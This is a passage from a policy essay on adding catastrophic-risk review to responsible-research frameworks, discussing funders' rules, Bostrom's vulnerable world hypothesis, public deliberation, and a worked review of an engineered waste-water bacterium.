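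The same two causes explain much of the omission in the other cases, except in work on pathogens, where the division between ethics and security mattered more. Both causes are easier to change than a principle would be. Agreeing on a limit is much harder, and without one, a team that asks about the worst case may still not know whether the answer means it should stop.

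## Proposals for bringing the two together

The simplest remedy is for funders to ask every applicant about catastrophe. Nathan and Hyams suggest adding global catastrophic risk to the norms that funding bodies already set out and reward. They do not draft a rule, but it is fairly clear how this would work, because scientists pay attention to the conditions attached to a grant. A senior microbiologist told them that "if you don't respect the rules, you won't get the funding."

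Nathan and Hyams also want more scientists to learn about the Collingridge dilemma and closer scrutiny of academic career incentives. They would like to know why effective altruism gets some scientists to think seriously about long-term consequences when ethics instruction often fails to. Those changes could take many years, whereas a funder could add a question to its form in the next round.

*Risk governance and 'responsible research and innovation' can be mutually supportive* (Florin, 2022) suggests that organisations could model their procedures for RRI on those they already use to identify, assess and manage risks. Managers would then have a familiar way to put RRI into practice, and individual researchers would have a set of questions to ask about their own work.

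Florin also wants risk governance to enhance innovation rather than constrain it. That is a sensible aim for most technologies, but anyone who reviews catastrophic risks must sometimes stop a project. The most obvious institution to take up the proposal, a risk governance centre at the Swiss university EPFL, closed in July 2023. Florin was its executive director, and it had run a workshop on the risks of synthetic biology, according to EPFL's *Evaluating the risks posed by synthetic biology*.

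In *Synthesise This*, Hamlyn (2022) considers how funders' rules could work alongside the law. Funders can act early and flexibly, for instance by setting stage gates, as they did for SPICE, or by requiring a "risk register" in which applicants list the wider risks of their work. Such rules are often harder to enforce than laws, but laws tend to apply late and address only narrow questions. When a company applies to sell a genetically modified organism in the EU, for example, the public may comment only on a summary of the application, and ethical and political objections fall outside the consultation.

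Hamlyn therefore wants both the law and the funders to change. A voluntary code can also serve as a first draft of a law. This would suit catastrophic risk, because a funder could find out which questions work before a government required everyone to answer them.

### What force the frameworks have in 2026

Adding catastrophe to a framework will achieve little if researchers can ignore the framework.

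The European Union still promotes the ideas behind RRI but no longer treats them as a single package. The current label is "open and responsible research and innovation", which the EU-funded project REINFORCING supports. *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation* (2025) draws on that project to recommend ways of including these ideas in public policy. Simone and Lindner urge the EU to build on this work in its next research programme (2028 to 2034) and warn against too narrow an approach. These recommendations come from supporters and are not binding.

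The next programme is not yet final. EUA (2026), which speaks for European universities, reports that the member states agreed on part of their position on 26 June. Their text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, leaves funding amounts for later negotiation. Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of 'Horizon Europe' 2028-2034 proposal* describes an earlier dispute over research with civil and military uses. If the programme funds more of this research, questions about misuse will matter more, whatever happens to RRI.

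| | Standing of RRI or ELSI | Who can refuse money for a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| EU | RRI survives mainly in separate themes and projects, while ethics review is compulsory | The Commission, after an ethics or security review |
| Britain | EPSRC updated AREA in January 2026, and UKRI uses questions on ethics and RRI to check for misuse | The research council |
| United States | ELSI has a guaranteed share of the NIH's genome budget, but few funders use RRI | The funding agency, under the 2026 policy on dangerous biology |

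Nathan and Hyams's proposal would be easiest to adopt in Britain, where UKRI would only need to add a sentence about catastrophe to questions it already asks. In the United States, ELSI researchers have funding but no authority over other people's grants. It would make more sense there to start with the new federal board on dangerous biology and give the public a larger part in its work.

### Changing research culture, or watching everyone?

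Sundaram thinks stricter rules alone are not enough. On this view, governance includes everything that shapes a technology, from what students learn to who funds professional societies.

Under these proposals, universities would teach compulsory modules on existential risk, adapted to each science. The modules might have little effect on doctoral students whose supervisors have no interest in the subject, because supervisors usually choose the research and control the funding. Sundaram therefore wants universities to support such students directly. Professional bodies would add global responsibility to their codes of ethics, which now deal mostly with matters such as plagiarism and consent. They would also disclose and reduce their links with industries that increase existential risk. Established scientists would speak out together, because many worry in private but are uneasy about saying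 so alone.

Sundaram's own research on community biology laboratories, where people experiment outside universities and companies, gives some support to this approach. Sundaram found laboratories that interview prospective members, make people work in pairs or groups, and require them to follow a code of ethics, whereas many outsiders imagine a lone amateur making a virus in a garage. In 2020 leaders of these laboratories and safety experts published a biosafety handbook. This is good evidence that people can create a careful culture without much pressure from the state, but weaker evidence that such a culture prevents catastrophes, since somebody with bad intentions could choose not to join.

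Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about that person. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no technology can be uninvented.

His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933 and wants other physicists to stop publishing related work. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. The secret eventually gets out, and people start destroying cities.

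Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone wants to forbid, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

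Bostrom argues that only much stronger policing and global governance would protect people against black balls in general. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officials send a drone or the police when they see something alarming. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total. He also suggests narrower measures for biology, such as background checks on some laboratory staff, licences for amateurs, and a small number of closely monitored DNA suppliers.

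Sundaram replies that science is too varied for one system run from the top, and that governments have long used surveillance to control people in the name of protecting them. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of oppression. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or make an overall judgement on whether the world should adopt these measures.

If a black ball were already public, Sundaram's methods would not be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Education that halved that number would still leave more than 4,000, and one might be enough. Bostrom guesses that halving the number would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent.

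Culture matters much more before a discovery, while a few scientists are still deciding what to work on. If a discovery cannot be undone, it is worth putting a lot of effort into influencing the people who might make it. There are also options between lectures and universal surveillance. The American rules on DNA orders, for example, are close to one of Bostrom's narrower measures and do not require monitoring everyone. Bostrom's case for universal surveillance depends on a dangerous technology that may not exist, while it is easy to foresee the power that such surveillance would give governments.

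### Asking the public

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to a small group of scholars deciding which catastrophes matter and what everyone else should give up to prevent them. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach". Its followers believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent this. On that definition, a fair and peaceful world that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reasonably suspect that most people would not call it one.

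"Democratising Risk" proposes studying the causes of human extinction separately from the question of what makes a future good. It also recommends that scholars state their moral assumptions and bring in people with different backgrounds and beliefs. Its most demanding proposal is that policies to reduce existential risk go through deliberative assemblies and wait for approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens.

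Cremer and Kemp give three main reasons for involving the public in decisions about catastrophic risk: the future of humanity belongs to everyone, groups whose members think differently tend to make better decisions, and citizens can veto a reckless plan because they would be among its victims. As evidence, they point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures.

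The evidence about famine is less relevant than it looks, because voters can see a famine and punish the government that allowed it, while most rare catastrophes have never happened and people seldom think of them without prompting. A varied group also needs some relevant knowledge. Its members might decide very well how much danger a new vaccine would justify, but would have little basis for estimating whether an engineered cell could survive in a river. An assembly is therefore better suited to setting limits on risk than to judging whether a particular experiment exceeds them.

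Cremer and Kemp are also somewhat unfair to Bostrom when they call extreme policing his "preferred solution". Their claim that a government could use his argument to justify such policing is more defensible.

### How a combined review might work

Suppose a university team asks a British funder for £2 million to make a bacterium that breaks down a toxic chemical in factory waste water. The bacterium would copy itself in the tank, so the factory would not have to keep buying more. The team plans to rewrite the bacterium's genetic code so that viruses that attack bacteria cannot infect it, because an infection could ruin the whole tank. As a safeguard, the team would make the bacterium dependent on a nutrient that does not exist in nature.

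No funder yet runs a review that covers both catastrophic risk and all four dimensions of responsible innovation, but one could start like this:

| Dimension | Question | The team's answer | What the funder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | What is the worst that this organism, or an obvious next version of it, could do? | Spread through rivers and displace natural bacteria, though this is very unlikely | Sends the proposal to specialists |
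| Reflexivity | Which assumption matters most for safety, and who outside the team has tried to disprove it? | That the cells die without the nutrient. Nobody has | Pays another laboratory to test it |
| Inclusion | Who would bear the risk, and what do they think of the purpose and the alternatives? | People who live downstream, whom the team has not asked | Arranges a discussion with residents |
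| Responsiveness | What result would make the team stop, and who would check? | Cells that survive without the nutrient. The team would check | Puts a limit in the grant and appoints an outside inspector |

Even if the team considers the worst case "very unlikely", the funder sends specialists any proposal for a project that could make an organism harder for bodies or ecosystems to control, make a disease spread more easily or do more harm, or cause irreversible damage. Resistance to viruses meets the first criterion because viruses help keep natural bacteria in check.

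The specialists include an ecologist, an infectious disease doctor, a containment engineer and a biosecurity expert, none of whom would benefit from the project. The outside laboratory reports that only one cell in a trillion survives without the nutrient. Even at that rate, about 1,000 cells would survive in a 1,000-litre tank, which could hold a million billion. If the team added a second, independent safeguard that failed just as rarely, the expected number would fall to one survivor in a billion tanks. The specialists ask for evidence that the two safeguards are independent, since a single mutation might defeat both.

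The residents ask whether the factory could instead use a purified enzyme, which would break down the chemical but could not reproduce. The team replies that this would probably work but cost three times as much. The specialists might never have asked, because their job was to judge how dangerous the bacterium was rather than whether it was needed.

The funder decides to pay £600,000 for work on the enzyme and for tests of the safeguards, in small sealed flasks and in cells that viruses can still infect. It refuses to fund the virus-resistant version.

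The specialists could have refused the whole project because of catastrophic risk, and the funder's directors could not have overruled them. The directors could have refused it for any good reason. The regulator for genetically modified organisms could also have stopped it, whoever funded it. The residents would have had no veto, but the funder would have had to answer their objections in public. This is a compromise, because an escaped organism would not stay in their river, and one town's residents should not be able to accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. A national citizens' assembly would have decided beforehand how strong the evidence of safety had to be for all projects of this kind.

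The biosecurity expert's notes on how someone could remove the safeguards stay confidential. The funder publishes the project's purpose, the general nature of the danger, the decision, the reasons and the conditions. Two of the residents read the confidential notes, under a duty of secrecy, and confirm that the published summary is fair. After two years, the funder must justify keeping anything secret for longer.

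The inspector repeats the survival test every year and before the team increases the volume tenfold. If the team changes the organism, or if anyone publishes evidence that a safeguard is weaker than expected, the specialists repeat their review. The inspections continue after the grant ends, for as long as anyone keeps the bacteria in a freezer. The funder also adds up the risks of all the projects it supports once a year, because each one may look acceptable by itself even if the total is not.

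This example is easier than many real cases because the danger is visible in the proposal. If a project looked harmless but produced a dangerous result that nobody expected, the same review would probably miss it unless the team reported the result.

### Objections to a combined review

Public discussion could spread dangerous knowledge. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that if you warn the world about an easy and destructive technology, "people will want to explore it. This is what academics do." Szilard faces the same difficulty in Bostrom's story. Stricter publication rules might not help much, since another interviewee feared that journals that cared less would benefit from them.

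In most cases reviewers can separate the purpose from the method. The residents needed to know that the bacterium would resist viruses, but not how to make it do so. Occasionally the idea itself is dangerous, as it was with the glass and the battery, and nobody can safely discuss the project in public. An assembly could still agree in advance on how officials should handle such cases. The public would lose some control, so officials should have to show that the idea itself is dangerous before using this exception.

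A second worry is that attention to catastrophe will crowd out attention to justice and everyday harms. Cremer and Kemp cite a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>54</sup> future people. On that assumption, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives. A reviewer who accepted this reasoning would spend no time on discrimination.

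Funders can avoid the problem by leaving such numbers out, since the death of a large share of the people now alive is bad enough to justify the review. They can also judge fairness separately, so that a project with unjust effects does not pass merely because it is unlikely to kill everyone. The extra work would be modest. If a funder received 10,000 applications a year and referred 1 per cent of them for review, with four specialists each spending five days on each referred application, it would need about 2,000 days of work, or roughly nine full-time people.

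Security bodies might also take over. Cremer and Kemp describe how governments justify emergency powers by pointing to a threat and then keep the powers afterwards. For example, fear of nuclear war led the United States to keep far more secrets and to give one person the authority to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, because a government may use more of them when its response is already failing.

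The risk of a takeover is real, and good intentions will not prevent it. In 2026 the American government would not describe how its arrangement for testing AI models worked. A civilian should therefore run the review, security experts should advise on misuse, and the law should specify what the reviewing body must publish. Any emergency powers should expire unless legislators renew them. Security analysts do not always want secrecy, as RAND's plan for preventing mirror life shows, but openness should not depend on which analysts take part.

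Many scientists already treat ethics as form-filling. Nathan and Hyams cite research in which scientists distanced themselves from ethics rules, often by joking about them. Applicants could soon learn which phrases satisfy a reviewer, or ask an AI model to write them. Bostrom adds that a risk assessment makes people safer only if it leads someone to take an extra precaution.

The best protection is to ask most applicants very little. A historian or a mathematician could answer the question about catastrophe in a minute, and only teams whose work met one of the criteria would have to write more. The criteria should be facts about the work, such as whether an organism resists viruses, because facts are harder to disguise than opinions. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers, as the new American board may do. If the answers never affect a grant, scientists will be right not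 to take the form seriously.

Finally, a funder has no power over a private company that does not want its money, or over a terrorist. Voluntary schemes leave large gaps. Hamlyn notes that few companies took part in voluntary reporting on nanomaterials, and that some of their data were incomplete. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that the DNA industry's voluntary screening covered only about 80 per cent of orders. The protection is much less than 80 per cent, because an attacker can choose a supplier that does not screen.

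This objection shows that funders cannot solve the whole problem, but they can at least avoid paying scientists to make a weapon easier for somebody else to build. Private companies need laws that apply regardless of who funds the work, such as licences for the most dangerous research. Under any version of RRI, stopping terrorists would remain a job for the police and DNA suppliers.

### Two bodies with a duty to refer

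Some of these difficulties would be smaller if separate bodies handled ethics and catastrophic risk. An ethics panel that held no secret information could hold all its discussions in public. A security panel could examine intelligence reports and methods of attack without having to decide what to tell the residents. Each panel would have the right experts and a clear responsibility, and neither subject could displace the other on the agenda. Horizon Europe's separate assessments of ethics and security show that a large funder can run both.

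But separation is also how catastrophe came to be overlooked. Each body may assume the other is dealing with a problem, as members of the genome programme's working group did with commercial interests. Suppose each panel, working carefully, would miss 20 per cent of dangerous projects. If their mistakes were independent, only 4 per cent would get past both. But if each took less care because the other existed, and missed half, 25 per cent would get past both, which is more than the 20 per cent that one careful panel would miss.

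A legal duty to refer cases would reduce this danger. Both panels would start by asking the same question about the worst outcome. The ethics panel would have to refer any project that met the criteria for catastrophic risk to the security panel, even if the ethics panel's members thought the danger exaggerated. The security panel would have to send back questions about the purpose of the research, the alternatives, and whether the people at risk had a say. Each panel would have to reply in writing by a deadline, and the funder could not release the money until both had finished.

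A separate committee for catastrophic risk is probably better for research on dangerous viruses and the most capable AI models, where reviewers have many secrets to protect. For most other research, one panel that can call in specialists would be simpler and would reduce the chance that a project is missed because two committees each leave it to the other.

Bodies that review dangerous research must also consult the public. The new American board will advise funding agencies on whether potentially dangerous experiments should receive federal money, but it does not have to consult the people who live near the laboratory. A rule could require that those residents receive a plain summary and that the board answer their objections before giving its advice. This would delay some experiments by a few weeks and would not reveal how to carry out any of them.
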